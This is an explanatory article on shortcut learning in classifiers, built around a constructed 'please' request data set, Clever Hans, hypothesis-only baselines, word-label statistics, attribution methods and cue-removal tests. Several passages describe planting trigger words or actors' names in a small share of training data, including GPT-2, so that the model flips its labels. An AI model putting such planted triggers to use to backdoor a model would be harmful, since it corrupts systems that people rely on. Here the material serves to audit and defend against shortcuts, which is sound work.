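# Shortcut learning: testing whether a classifier relies on a single surface cue, and repairing it

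## What it means for a classifier to take a shortcut

Shortcut learning happens when a machine learning system passes its tests using a rule that its designers did not intend and that fails on other data. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) grouped cases from many fields under that name. In one case, a program that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans did well on scans from the hospitals that had supplied its training examples, but surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. The program had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance by a metal token visible on the scan. Because pneumonia is more common at some hospitals than at others, it could guess the diagnosis reasonably well from the hospital alone.

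The pneumonia detector is a classifier, a program that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels, here "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". The designers supply examples with the right labels attached (the training data), and a training procedure adjusts the program until its outputs mostly match those labels. Nobody writes the rule for choosing a label by hand. Any property of the input that helps predict the label is a cue, whether or not anyone wanted the classifier to use it. The metal token and a shadow on the lung are both cues. The intended feature is the property the designers wanted the classifier to use, here the signs of disease.

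### The request example

In language, a cue can be as small as one word. Suppose a classifier is meant to decide whether the speaker of a spoken utterance is making a request. The intended feature is whether the speaker is trying to get the listener to do something. Listeners gather this from the words taken together and from the prosody (pitch, loudness, timing and pauses). "You're closing the window" can be an observation or an order, depending on how it sounds.

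The data set below is a constructed one. Nobody recorded these 1,000 utterances, and the round numbers are there for the arithmetic.

| | With "please" | Without "please" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Other utterances | 25 | 475 | 500 |
| Total | 425 | 575 | 1,000 |

The rule "please means request, and no please means no request" correctly classifies the 400 requests that contain the word and the 475 other utterances that lack it, for an accuracy of 87.5% on the 1,000 utterances. Blind guessing would get 50%. The rule therefore looks like a good classifier in an ordinary test, although it only checks for one word. It would classify "Could you pass the salt?" as not a request and "He never says please" as a request. Its 125 errors are all in two cells of the table, the requests without the word and the other utterances with it, and it misclassifies every utterance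 in those cells.

"Please" is much rarer in real conversation. Chalfoun, Rossi and Stivers (2025), in *The Magic Word?*, studied about 17 hours of video of everyday American and British English and found "please" in 69 of 1,060 requests, or 7%. People asked with imperatives, questions, statements such as "I need X", and an outstretched hand. They used "please" mainly when the listener had already shown some unwillingness or was busy with something the request would interrupt. A rate of 80%, as in the table, would have to come from the way someone collected the data, for example by having volunteers read out polite commands. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, calls such correlations sampling-induced and contrasts them with world-induced correlations, which also exist outside the data set. For example, waterbirds are on water more often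 than landbirds are.

### Four sets of decision rules

Whether a test exposes the "please" rule depends on where the test data come from. Researchers usually split one dataset at random, train on one part and test on the other. Both parts then follow the same distribution, so the second is called an i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") test set. "Please" will be about as strongly associated with requests in the test part as in the training part. An out-of-distribution (o.o.d.) test set differs from the training data in some systematic way. For the request classifier, recordings of unscripted conversation would be an o.o.d. test set.

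Geirhos and colleagues use this difference to sort decision rules, meaning all the possible ways of getting from an input to a label, into four sets. Each set lies inside the one before it:

1. All possible rules, useless ones included. "Every utterance is a request" is such a rule.
2. The rules that fit the training data. Some of these merely memorise the training examples and fail on any new ones.
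3. The rules that also pass an i.i.d. test.
4. The intended solution, which passes o.o.d. tests as well.

A shortcut is a rule that works on test data from the same distribution as the training data (i.i.d. data) but is not the intended rule. It fails on data where the cue it relies on no longer predicts the label.

One demonstration trained a very small, fully connected network with three layers to classify simple pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer matched the object. It had learned to classify by location, whereas a person would have used shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the training pictures, since the moons were smaller than the stars.

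No ordinary test could have revealed this. In the pictures with the original layout, the location rule and the shape rule give the same answer every time. Two rules that agree on every input a distribution can produce will get the same score on any sample from it, so a larger test set of the same kind is no help. What separates them is a star in a place where only moons used to be. The design of the network matters as well: Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters all over the picture, could not have taken this particular shortcut. (Why training so often settles on the easier rule is a question of its own.)

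Unlike the cue in the stars and moons example, "please" is an imperfect cue for requests, so the i.i.d. test set contains exceptions that are evidence against the rule. The overall score hides this evidence, because a classifier that used the whole utterance and made scattered mistakes might also score 87.5%. Checking the requests without "please" separately can distinguish that classifier from one that relies on "please", but this would be impossible if the data contained no exceptions.

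Benchmarks for current language models have the same weakness. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, deleted every noun from MNLI, a standard test in which a system must say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Human readers find many of the resulting items difficult or impossible to label, but the systems that answer directly, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, kept 36% to 72% of their performance above chance. RoBERTa, an older model trained specifically on the task, fell from 87.8% accuracy to roughly 73%, where chance is 33%. On ANLI, a benchmark whose items people wrote to fool strong models, the same systems kept only 14% to 29%.

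To test whether the models had simply memorised MNLI, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis wrote 368 new items that none of the models can have seen. All eight large language models still kept more of their performance on items written in MNLI's style than on items written without its known cues. Only Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, kept about as much on ANLI as on the original MNLI (38% against 43%), and that comparison rests on 400 items per task. A high MNLI score, even from a very capable model, is therefore weak evidence that the model solved the task as intended.

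Not everyone defines a shortcut by its failure on different data. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, observe that the field still lacks a unified formal definition. Besides the definition by generalisation they list a causal one (the feature correlates with the label without causing it) and one by robustness (small adversarial changes to the input can upset the feature). Their own proposal compares two features by looking at pairs of inputs on which the features conflict. Applied to the request example, it goes like this:

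- Take pairs of utterances that differ in "please" but have the same correct label. S(please) is the share of pairs to which the classifier gives the same label, minus the share that really have the same label.
- Take pairs that agree in "please" but have different correct labels, and compute S(request) in the same way.
- The shortcut bias is half of S(request) minus S(please), and runs from 0 to 1.

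The pure "please" rule separates every pair of the first kind, although all of them belong together, so S(please) is 0 − 1 = −1. It also groups every pair of the second kind, although none of them belong together, so S(request) is 1 − 0 = 1. The bias is 1, the maximum. A perfect classifier scores 0 on both measures and has no bias. Li and colleagues prove that if a perfectly correct feature exists, any classifier that is sometimes but not always right has at least one shortcut feature relative to that feature. By this definition, nearly every real classifier takes a shortcut somewhere, so it is more informative to measure the size of the bias for a particular cue.

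Which feature is the intended one depends on the task, and no formula decides it. A model that sorts birds by the background of the photograph takes a shortcut if the task is to identify the bird. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out that if the task is to identify the habitat, the background is the relevant feature and the bird is the distraction. Similarly, "please" is a legitimate feature for a program that measures politeness.

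### Clever Hans and the rats

The best-known shortcut predates computers. In 1904, people in Berlin were talking about Hans, a horse whose owner, the retired mathematics teacher Wilhelm von Osten, had apparently taught him to calculate, read and recognise musical notes. Hans answered questions by tapping a hoof, even when strangers asked them and von Osten was absent. In September, a commission of thirteen men reported that it had found no tricks.

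In *Clever Hans* (1907), Oskar Pfungst describes the experiments he carried out on the horse Hans between 13 October and 29 November 1904, under the psychologist Carl Stumpf. He compared questions to which the questioner knew the answer with questions to which nobody present did. For sums, Hans's owner, von Osten, whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that neither man knew the total. Hans got 3 of 31 right, compared with 29 of 31 when the men knew the total. Pfungst also fitted the horse with large blinders. Hans answered correctly in 89% of the 56 trials in which he could see the questioner, but in only 2 of the 35 in which he certainly could not.

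Hans watched the questioner's head. He began to tap when people bent forward very slightly to look at his hoof. At the expected number they unknowingly jerked their heads up a tiny bit, and he stopped. Pfungst then deliberately gave the signal at the wrong moment. He asked for 3 plus 4 but stayed bent forward until the count reached 14, and Hans tapped 14. Twenty-six tests of this kind had the same result. The blinders had shown that Hans needed to see something, and these tests showed that the movement alone determined his answer, whatever the sum was.

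According to Stumpf, no one before that autumn had asked Hans a question that nobody present could answer. Thousands of spectators had watched him for months, but in the demonstrations that persuaded them, the head movement coincided with the right answer, just as shape coincided with location in the pictures of stars and moons. More demonstrations of the same kind could not have shown whether Hans was working out the answer or responding to the movement.

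Geirhos and colleagues tell a similar story about rats. The rats seemed to find their way through a maze by telling apart subtle shades of colour, which was surprising because the rat's retina supports only crude colour vision. They were in fact smelling the paint on the walls, and the ability vanished once the experimenters controlled for odour. The story rests on a personal communication from the early 1990s, which the teller confirmed by email in 2019. There are no published trials to inspect, as there are for Hans.

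### Correlation, encoding and reliance

We can make three separate claims about a cue: that it correlates with the label, that a model encodes it, and that the model relies on it. People often offer evidence for one of these claims as if it settled another.

In the table above, 94% of the utterances with "please" are requests, against 17% of those without it. This correlation in the data makes a shortcut possible, but a classifier may or may not take it. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes two models that differed in how much they relied on the same cue. About a fifth of the horse pictures in a widely used image collection had a source tag in the corner, which no one had noticed. Both models recognised horses very well on the standard test. When the researchers cut the tag out of horse pictures,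 the first model's decision for "horse" weakened considerably, while the second model's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the first model changed its answer from "car" to "horse".

The second model also took a shortcut, using the uniform blue padding added at the edges of the pictures to make them square as a cue for aeroplanes. A result about reliance applies only to one model and one cue, so a model that doesn't rely on one cue may still rely on another. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers* (2026) describes tests with five planted correlations, four of which the classifiers appear to have learned as shortcuts.

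A model encodes a cue if someone can recover information about the cue from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. The standard tool for checking this is a probe, a second, usually simple classifier trained to predict the cue from those activations. A successful probe does not prove that the model uses the cue, though it is easy to mistake for proof.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested that inference in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They trained models on MNLI sentence pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Probes still recovered tense from these models with 78% to 83% accuracy, where chance was 50%, and did about as well on models whose training data had mixed tenses. Much of the tense information seems to have come from the pretrained word vectors the models started with. When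 models started with random vectors instead and were trained on the full training data, probe accuracy was only 60% to 63%.

The point still holds for today's larger models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, lists "the model uses this property" among the conclusions that a probe cannot support. It adds that a failed probe does not show the information is absent, since the probe may be too simple to find it. If the model does use the information, however, the information must be present, because an output cannot change with a word unless something inside the model also changes.

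A classifier relies on a cue to the extent that the cue changes its output. Testing for reliance takes an intervention, as with the blinders or the tag on the Ferrari, in which we change only the cue and see how the output changes. Suppose two classifiers trained on the 1,000 utterances both give "Please close the door" a 0.95 probability of being a request. When we remove "please", the probability drops to 0.90 in the first and 0.20 in the second. The second relies on the word far more, even though the correlation in their training data was identical and a probe might well find the word in both. The first uses "please" as one piece of evidence among others, which is reasonable in data where the word is informative. Without the word, the second no longer recognises the request, although the speaker still wants the door closed.

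## Finding the cues a classifier could be using

We could compare those two classifiers only because we already suspected "please". In a real data set, the cue may be a word nobody thinks about, a habit of the people who wrote the examples, or a noise on the recordings. We have to identify a cue before we can remove it and measure the effect. It makes sense to search in order of increasing effort, first checking whether part of the input predicts the label when it shouldn't, then counting how often each word appears with each label, then looking at which words drive a trained model's outputs, and finally reading or listening to examples.

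### Withholding part of the input

A partial-input baseline is a classifier that is given only a part of the input that should not be enough to do the task. If the baseline does clearly better than guessing, that part contains a cue.

The best-known use is in natural language inference (NLI), the task behind MNLI. Each example pairs a premise with a hypothesis, a sentence that may or may not follow from it. Without the premise there is usually no right answer, because a hypothesis such as "A man is asleep" follows from some premises and contradicts others. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on the hypotheses alone for each of ten NLI data sets. On SNLI, a collection of about 550,000 pairs, it reached 69% accuracy, compared with 34% for always giving the most common label. On MNLI it reached about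 55%, compared with 35%. It beat the most common label on six of the ten data sets, and on one of those it also beat the best published system, which used both sentences (86.6% against 80.6%).

The way people created the SNLI data explains the result. Paid workers saw the caption of a photograph and wrote one sentence for each label. Captions mostly describe people doing things, so a quick way to write a contradiction is to say that the people are asleep or that nobody is there. In the hypotheses that Poliak and colleagues counted, "Nobody" occurred 52 times, always in a contradiction, and "sleeping" occurred 108 times, 88% of them in contradictions.

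A high score does not always come from an accident of this kind. The data set on which the baseline beat the best system contains hypotheses such as "Experts were sentient" and "The campaign was sentient", which anyone who knows the words can judge without a premise. The score also does not identify the cue, as *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey of ways to expose weaknesses in NLI, points out. It is a result about the data, and a model that sees the whole input may not use the cue. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) examines whether models do so in NLI. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) makes the same distinction between data and model for a newer task, judging where an AI agent's work went wrong.

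A low score is even weaker evidence. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) describes a version of SNLI in which each premise and each hypothesis contains a code word, and the two words together encode the label. Each of the three labels has three pairs of code words, and no single code word identifies a label. In the extreme version of this data set, a classifier that sees only one sentence cannot beat chance, but one that sees both can get every label from the code words without understanding either sentence.

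We could give the request classifier only the first two words of each utterance, or put the words in alphabetical order. A score far above 50% would be a reason to look for the words responsible.

### The word "not" in an argument test

The standard example of a single lexical marker, a cue consisting of one word or fixed phrase, comes from a test of reasoning about arguments. Each item gives a claim, a reason for it, and two candidates for the warrant, the unstated assumption that connects the reason to the claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use Google. The correct warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do, which would support the opposite claim.

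BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, reached 77% on this test in its best run. People without training averaged 80%. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, found this suspicious, because the items call for knowledge about the world that nobody had supplied, and the training set had only 1,210 items. They looked for words that gave the answer away and defined two measures:

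- A cue is applicable to an item if it occurs in one of the two warrants and not in the other. Its **productivity** is the share of applicable items in which the warrant with the cue is the right one.
- Its **coverage** is the share of all items to which it is applicable.

With two options, any cue with a productivity above 50% is better than guessing. The strongest single word was "not", with a productivity of 61% and a coverage of 64%. Someone who picked the warrant containing "not", and guessed when both or neither contained it, would score 0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.50, or about 57%.

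That is far from 77%, and on the test items alone "not" was almost useless, with a productivity of 52%, so it cannot be the whole explanation. Niven and Kao found other words with some predictive value, such as "is", "do" and "are", and pairs such as "will not". To measure the total effect of cues in the warrants, they ran a partial-input baseline. BERT peaked at 71% on the warrants alone, without the reason or the claim. Its peak was 75% with the reason added and 73% with the claim added instead. Niven and Kao add these gains of four and two points to the 71% and conclude that cues account for the full 77%. That sum is unreliable because it combines best runs. In the median run, BERT did worse with the reason or the claim added (57% and 50%) than on the warrants alone (68%).

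Niven and Kao's mirrored test set is much better evidence. If we negate the claim in the Google item, the wrong warrant becomes the right one. They did this for every item and added the new items to the old ones. Each warrant is then right once and wrong once, so any rule that looks only at the warrants scores exactly 50%. Someone who follows the arguments should do about as well as before. BERT, trained on the original items, scored at most 53%, with a median of about 50%.

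The mirroring only neutralises cues in the warrants. When Niven and Kao also trained on negated items, accuracy rose above chance again. They attributed this to combinations of words in the claim and warrant, much like the code words split between two sentences.

On the items that were easy for each model, BERT relied on "not" less than two simpler models did, and seemed to have learned when to ignore the word and use subtler cues. Checking only for "not" would therefore have made BERT look like the sounder model. But all three models fell to chance on the mirrored items, so low reliance on the most obvious word is poor evidence that a strong model has no shortcut.

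### Counting words against labels

Niven and Kao's measures need a list of candidate words, and the obvious way to get one is to count how often every word in the data occurs with each label. Some words will go with a label by luck, especially rare ones. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, therefore use a statistical test. Take the n examples that contain a word, and let p̂ be the share of them that have a given label. If the word had nothing to do with the label, this share would be close to p₀, which is 1/2 for two equally common labels and 1/3 for three. Then

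z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

is the word's departure from chance, in standard deviations.

In the request example, "please" occurs in 425 utterances, and 400 of them are requests. Chance would give 212.5 requests with a standard deviation of 10.3, so z is 187.5/10.3, or about 18. Testing thousands of words at once requires a strict threshold. For the 28,000 words of SNLI, Gardner and colleagues divided a significance level of 0.01 by 28,000, which gives a z threshold of about 5. "Please" would still pass that threshold if only 62% of the utterances containing it were requests.

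| Measure for "please" | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Precision: share of utterances with the word that are requests | 400/425 | 94.1% |
| Coverage: share of all utterances that contain the word | 425/1,000 | 42.5% |
| Odds ratio: odds of a request with the word, divided by the odds without it | (400/25)/(100/475) | 76 |
| z | (0.941 − 0.5)/√(0.25/425) | 18.2 |

All four are worth computing, because a word can score high on one and low on another. A word that occurs once has a precision of 100% and a z of only 1. For a given precision, z grows with the square root of n, so in a data set 100 times as large, a word found in 42,500 utterances would have the same z of 18 if just 54.4% of them were requests. A high z is evidence that a correlation is real, while precision and the odds ratio measure how strong it is.

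Weak correlations between common words and labels may still matter. The words most strongly tied to the "neutral" label in SNLI by this test were "for" and "to", which are hard to spot by eye. Gardner and colleagues gave trained models single-word inputs and compared the 50 words with the highest z for a label with the 50 lowest. On SNLI, the model's average probability for that label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the first group. On RTE, a data set about a hundredth the size, the difference was 2 points. The researchers concede that one-word inputs are very unnatural, so the experiment may not show how a model treats the same words inside a sentence.

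Collecting more data in the same way doesn't weaken the cue. Suppose that "please" originally appeared in 400 requests and 400 other utterances, and that the collectors, perhaps without noticing, threw out 15 of every 16 of those other utterances. That leaves the 25 in the table. In general, if they reject a proportion r of the examples that have the word and the "wrong" label, the word's precision, meaning the share of the remaining examples with the word that have the "right" label, becomes 1/(2 − r). This doesn't depend on the amount of data, so with ten times as many utterances the precision would still be about 94%, and z would rise to 58.

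People who build data sets can use the test before releasing them. In *JAMP*, Sugimoto, Onoe and Yanaka (2023) ran it while generating a Japanese data set about time and tense from templates, and they changed templates and vocabulary wherever a word predicted the label. In the end, only one word still stood out clearly, and by a small margin.

### Which correlations are worth testing

Gardner and colleagues treat every departure from chance as a defect because they think no single word should predict the label in a task that requires understanding language. They argue that meaning lies in how words combine. A film review containing "amazing" is usually favourable, but the word can also appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence, and a competent speaker would not judge a review by that word alone. Gardner and colleagues call a task in which no single feature is informative a competency problem.

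One objection is that "amazing" does express praise. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, call the word a genuine feature, one that reflects the world rather than the data set. People rarely spell out the whole context, so a reader needs default assumptions, for example that someone who gets a gift is happy. A model could not learn these assumptions from data without any such regularities.

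They also show that balancing single words isn't enough. Suppose a dataset has two positive reviews, "very good" and "not bad", and two negative ones, "very bad" and "not good". Each word appears in one positive and one negative review, so the word test finds nothing. A model can still memorise the pairs, and if it has learned that "very good" means praise, it will get "not very good" wrong. We could balance the pairs too, and then longer combinations, but once every combination up to the length of the longest text is balanced, the texts no longer contain any information a model could use to predict the labels.

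Part of this dispute is about purpose. Gardner and colleagues accept that a system built only to sort film reviews should use the word "amazing". They are concerned with data meant to test whether a machine understands language. Someone auditing a classifier for use instead needs to distinguish the correlations that will fail from those that will hold.

*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) suggests testing a cue by changing the word and checking whether the correct label changes. Suppose the reviewers in some data set like pizza, so that in "the pizza was amazing" both "pizza" and "amazing" correlate with praise. The sentence is still praise if we change "pizza" to "movie", but not if we change "amazing" to "greasy". Other reviewers could easily dislike pizza, though it's hard to imagine any who use "amazing" as an insult. A correlation like that of "pizza", where changing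 the word doesn't change the correct label, tends to break on new data.

Word counts can't show which correlations are a threat, so someone who knows the task has to decide. Using a small artificial grammar, Eisenstein shows that words are uncorrelated with the label only when several proportions balance exactly, so in real data nearly every word will correlate with the label. In the perfectly balanced case, where negated and plain sentences are equally common, neither "isn't" nor "delicious" correlates with sentiment, although changing either word would reverse the sentiment.

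Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, express the distinction as two probabilities. For a given feature and label, the probability of necessity is the chance that replacing the feature in an example that has both would change the correct label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example that has neither would make that label correct. Both probabilities are low for a director's name in a film review. The word "not" in an NLI example is often necessary but rarely sufficient.

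The choice of test depends on whether the cue is necessary. If it is unnecessary, we can replace it and expect the output to stay the same. If it is necessary, the output should change, so the same test would count a good model as faulty. We can instead compare examples that all contain the cue but have different labels, though the results are harder to interpret because the examples must also differ in something else. Joshi and colleagues tested RoBERTa on pairs in which most words of the hypothesis also occur in the premise but the hypothesis does not follow. It got 94% right on pairs from MNLI and 56% on a set that other researchers had built for the purpose, which contains constructions that are rare in MNLI.

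By these standards, "please" is a strong candidate. Its z is too high to be due to chance, and it appears in enough examples to affect a large part of the test score. We can usually delete it without changing the correct label. "Please close the door" is a request with or without the word, although "Coffee, please" is less clear because "Coffee" alone might be the answer to a question. The correlation is also unlikely to hold in use, because Chalfoun and colleagues found the word in only 7% of everyday requests. "Could" might also have a high z in the same data, but it is a weaker candidate because it is part of how English forms a request. Deleting it from "Could you pass the salt?" damages the sentence, so a drop in accuracy would be hard to interpret.

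### Attribution scores

Counting shows what a model could have learned from the data. Attribution methods need a trained model but not its training data, and they score each word of an input by how much it contributed to the output. If "please" consistently gets the top score across requests, it becomes a candidate cue.

The methods give conflicting results. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) applies four of them to the same BERT model's output for a film review. One gives the word "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence, two give it the lowest, and the fourth puts it in the middle. Judging which method is right requires knowing what the model used. Asking people to mark the important words doesn't settle this, because a model may use different words than a person would. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of these methods, recommends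 planting a shortcut, as Bastings and colleagues did, so that the right answer is known in advance.

Researchers planted invented words in ordinary data sets of film reviews and online comments. In the simplest version, one invented word always meant label 0 and another always meant label 1. In one harder version, the label depended on whether a second word was also present, and in another it depended on the order of the two words. These examples made each data set 20% larger. Models trained on this data got almost 100% on a test set in which only the planted words gave the label, while models trained on the original data got 50%. The first group must therefore have used the planted words.

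The table below shows the share of planted words that each method ranked at the top, as a range over the three data sets. BERT is the model from the argument test, and the LSTM is an older kind of network that reads a text word by word.

| Method | BERT, one word | BERT, two words | LSTM, one word | LSTM, two words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient: how strongly the output reacts to a small change in the word's vector | 0.99 | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.56 |
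| Gradient times input: the same, multiplied by the word's vector | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 | 1.00 | 0.35–0.92 |
| Integrated gradients: gradients averaged on the way from a blank input to the real one | 0.69–0.99 | 0.47–0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71–0.87 |
| LIME: blank out random sets of words many times and fit a simple model to the results | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 |

The plain gradient was nearly perfect for BERT and mediocre for the LSTM, and gradient times input did best where the shortcut was a single word in an LSTM. The gradient is a list of numbers, and the results above use its length as a vector. Averaging the numbers instead, as some earlier work had done, cut the share for BERT to between 0.34 and 0.46. A method therefore needs testing on the type of model being audited, with a planted shortcut of the type the auditor suspects. Even when a method highlights both words of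 an ordered pair, someone still has to work out that the order matters.

Invented words that always give away the label are also easy to find. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) used more realistic cues. They planted actors' names in film reviews and trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on them. One name occurred only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. Although just 0.3% of the training reviews contained a planted name, accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84% to 54% when the "negative" actor appeared in them, and accuracy on negative reviews fell from 70% to 33% when the "positive" actor did.

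Accuracy still fell by 4 points on reviews with the opposite label when each name appeared in only 0.1% of the training reviews, about 25 of them, and 80% of those shared a label. A name that goes with one label in 20 of 25 reviews has a z of 3, below the threshold of 5 used for SNLI, so the word test can miss cues that reduce accuracy.

Eshuijs and colleagues then checked whether attribution scores could tell a planted name from a random one. LIME did this better than integrated gradients. Their own method finds the parts of the network that push the output towards a label and traces them back to the input words they use. It did about as well as LIME on one measure and better on another, with one pass through the model instead of 3,000. The researchers tested it only on names, and they warn that if a model uses the whole sentence properly, the information may collect at the final full stop,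 which would get a misleadingly high score.

When a classifier takes two kinds of input, an audit can start by checking which kind determined the output. For classifiers that combine images with text, *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) measures how much of each output is due to the image, the text, and the two combined, then compares the result with the usual pattern for a reference group. The method flagged all of the planted image shortcuts and 73.8% of the planted text shortcuts, with no false alarms, on small pools of 10 to 15 inputs per group. It requires a reference group that is itself free of the shortcut, which is easy to arrange in an experiment but harder in an audit.

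### Cues that no word list contains

On one of the ten NLI data sets, Poliak and colleagues' hypothesis-only classifier did better than always guessing the most common label, even though hardly any frequent words predicted a label. They read 200 of the hypotheses and noticed that many were ungrammatical. A program had made the hypotheses by swapping in paraphrases, and a bad paraphrase tended to produce both a grammatical error and the label "not entailed". Whatever the correct label, the sentences that the classifier called entailed were more often grammatical. Among the entailed sentences they read, 88% of those it called entailed were grammatical, against 68% of those it called not entailed. Among the sentences that were not entailed, the figures were 38% and 20%.

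Position can also be a cue. Some benchmarks give a system the record of an AI agent's failed attempt at a task and ask which step caused the failure. According to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), replaying the attempts confirmed a decisive step in only 11.1% of the failures in one such benchmark. When there is no decisive step, the label is a convention, usually the point where the agent gave up, so a rule that always answers "the last step" is almost always right. On the failures with a confirmed step, even the best position-based rule performed close to random.

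Language models can help with this kind of reading by proposing patterns, which then need testing like any other candidate. For sound, *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers* describes a way to automate most of the listening. It works in four steps:

1. Divide each clip into pieces of a tenth of a second, silence different pieces, and record how the classifier's output changes. This identifies the moments that the decision depends on.
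2. Keep the most important tenth of the clip, silence the rest, and have six audio-language models describe what they hear.
3. Have a text model pick out five descriptions that recur across 30 clips of a class and are distinctive of that class.
4. Keep a description if at least three of the six audio models support it.

The method clearly named three of the four planted sounds that the classifiers had learned to rely on. It returned "laughter" for the applause classifier, "male speech" for the car classifier and "speaking" for the liquids classifier. For the bird classifier, which relied on wind, it returned only "continuous sound". It did not return planted sounds for classifiers that had not learned them.

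Despite that last result, some of the descriptions were probably inaccurate. For an applause classifier trained without laughter, the list included "explosion", probably a mishearing of the applause itself, and "beep", which may have been music cut off abruptly. It also included "crowd noise", which was really present, since 21 of the 30 applause clips had labels for crowd sounds. Nobody had planted that correlation, but the classifier may well have been using it.

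The same approach would suit the request classifier. If the volunteers recorded all the requests in one session and the other utterances in another, the classifier could predict the label from the hum of a room or the click of a microphone, which no transcript would contain. Even a description as vague as "continuous sound" would prompt someone to play the clips.

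## Removing the cue and reading the drop

Word counts suggest that a classifier might rely on "please", but only an intervention can show whether a particular classifier does. A removal test deletes the cue from the test items, keeps the classifier fixed, and measures how its behaviour changes. The hard parts are removing the word without changing anything else that matters and interpreting the size of the drop.

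### Four ways to take out a word

| Method | "Please close the door" becomes | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "Close the door" | The remaining words may be ungrammatical or mean something else |
| Masking | "____ close the door" | The classifier may never have met the blank symbol in training |
| Substitution | "Today close the door" | The new word has associations of its own |
| Counterfactual edit | "I'd like you to close the door" | The rewrite may change other things, including the correct label |

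A counterfactual edit is a minimal rewrite that removes the cue without changing the correct label. Deleting "please" is enough for "Please close the door", but "Coffee" alone is ambiguous, so an editor could rewrite "Coffee, please" as "I'd like a coffee".

Masking is less neutral than it looks, because a classifier's response to a symbol that was absent from its training is partly arbitrary. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) gives an extreme case, in which BERT is trained to judge the sentiment of single words and the word is then masked. The input is now always the same blank, which never occurred in that training, so the output depends largely on accidents such as the random seed. Comparing it with the output for "superb" reveals little about what the model learned about "superb".

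They also compared five ways of removing words from the input to BERT and RoBERTa, with 20%, 50% or 80% of the words removed at random. They took a smaller loss of accuracy as a sign that the edited inputs were closer to the training data. The two best methods were replacing the words with the mask symbol and switching off the model's attention to them. On film-review sentences, RoBERTa lost up to 4.7 points more with deletion than with attention switched off, and BERT lost up to 10.5 points more when the words' vectors were replaced with zeros than with the mask symbol. Averaging over plausible replacement words was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method. This ranking may not apply to deleting one optional word such as "please", which usually leaves an ordinary English sentence, because these tests removed at least a fifth of the text.

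Models not fine-tuned on the data in question may be more sensitive. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* describes such a test on a general-purpose Gemma model.

Masking words, erasing them and switching off attention often produced inputs outside the model's usual distribution. This 2024 paper recommends rewrites by an editor model, which stayed within that distribution.

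Substitution has a similar problem. A common way to neutralise a column in a table of data is to shuffle it, so that each item gets another item's value. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that importance scores based on unrestricted shuffling are flawed, because the model has to extrapolate to combinations unlike its training data. The equivalent here would be to replace "please" with a random word from another utterance, which might give "Salt close the door".

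Blanks can also push a classifier towards one label. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a brain scan that a model correctly labelled "tumour" until they blacked out irrelevant parts. The model's answer then changed to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. A tester can measure this bias by removing random parts of many inputs and comparing how often each label comes out before and after. If p is a label's share on intact inputs and q its share on masked ones, the divergence is the sum of q ln(q/p) over the labels. If masking random words lowers a two-label classifier's share of "request" outputs from 42.5% to 30%, the divergence is 0.30 ln(0.30/0.425) + 0.70 ln(0.70/0.575), or about 0.033. Masking that left the shares unchanged would give 0.

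Sridhar and colleagues correct the bias without retraining the model by fitting a linear adjustment to its output scores, so that its answers on masked inputs match those on intact ones. In a removal test, we would have to fit the adjustment on inputs with random words masked. If we fitted it on inputs without "please", it could undo the change we want to measure. A quicker check is to give the classifier an input made only of blanks. *What You Read is What You Classify* (2026) reports that a classifier that averages over all input positions did not give a neutral output on such an input.

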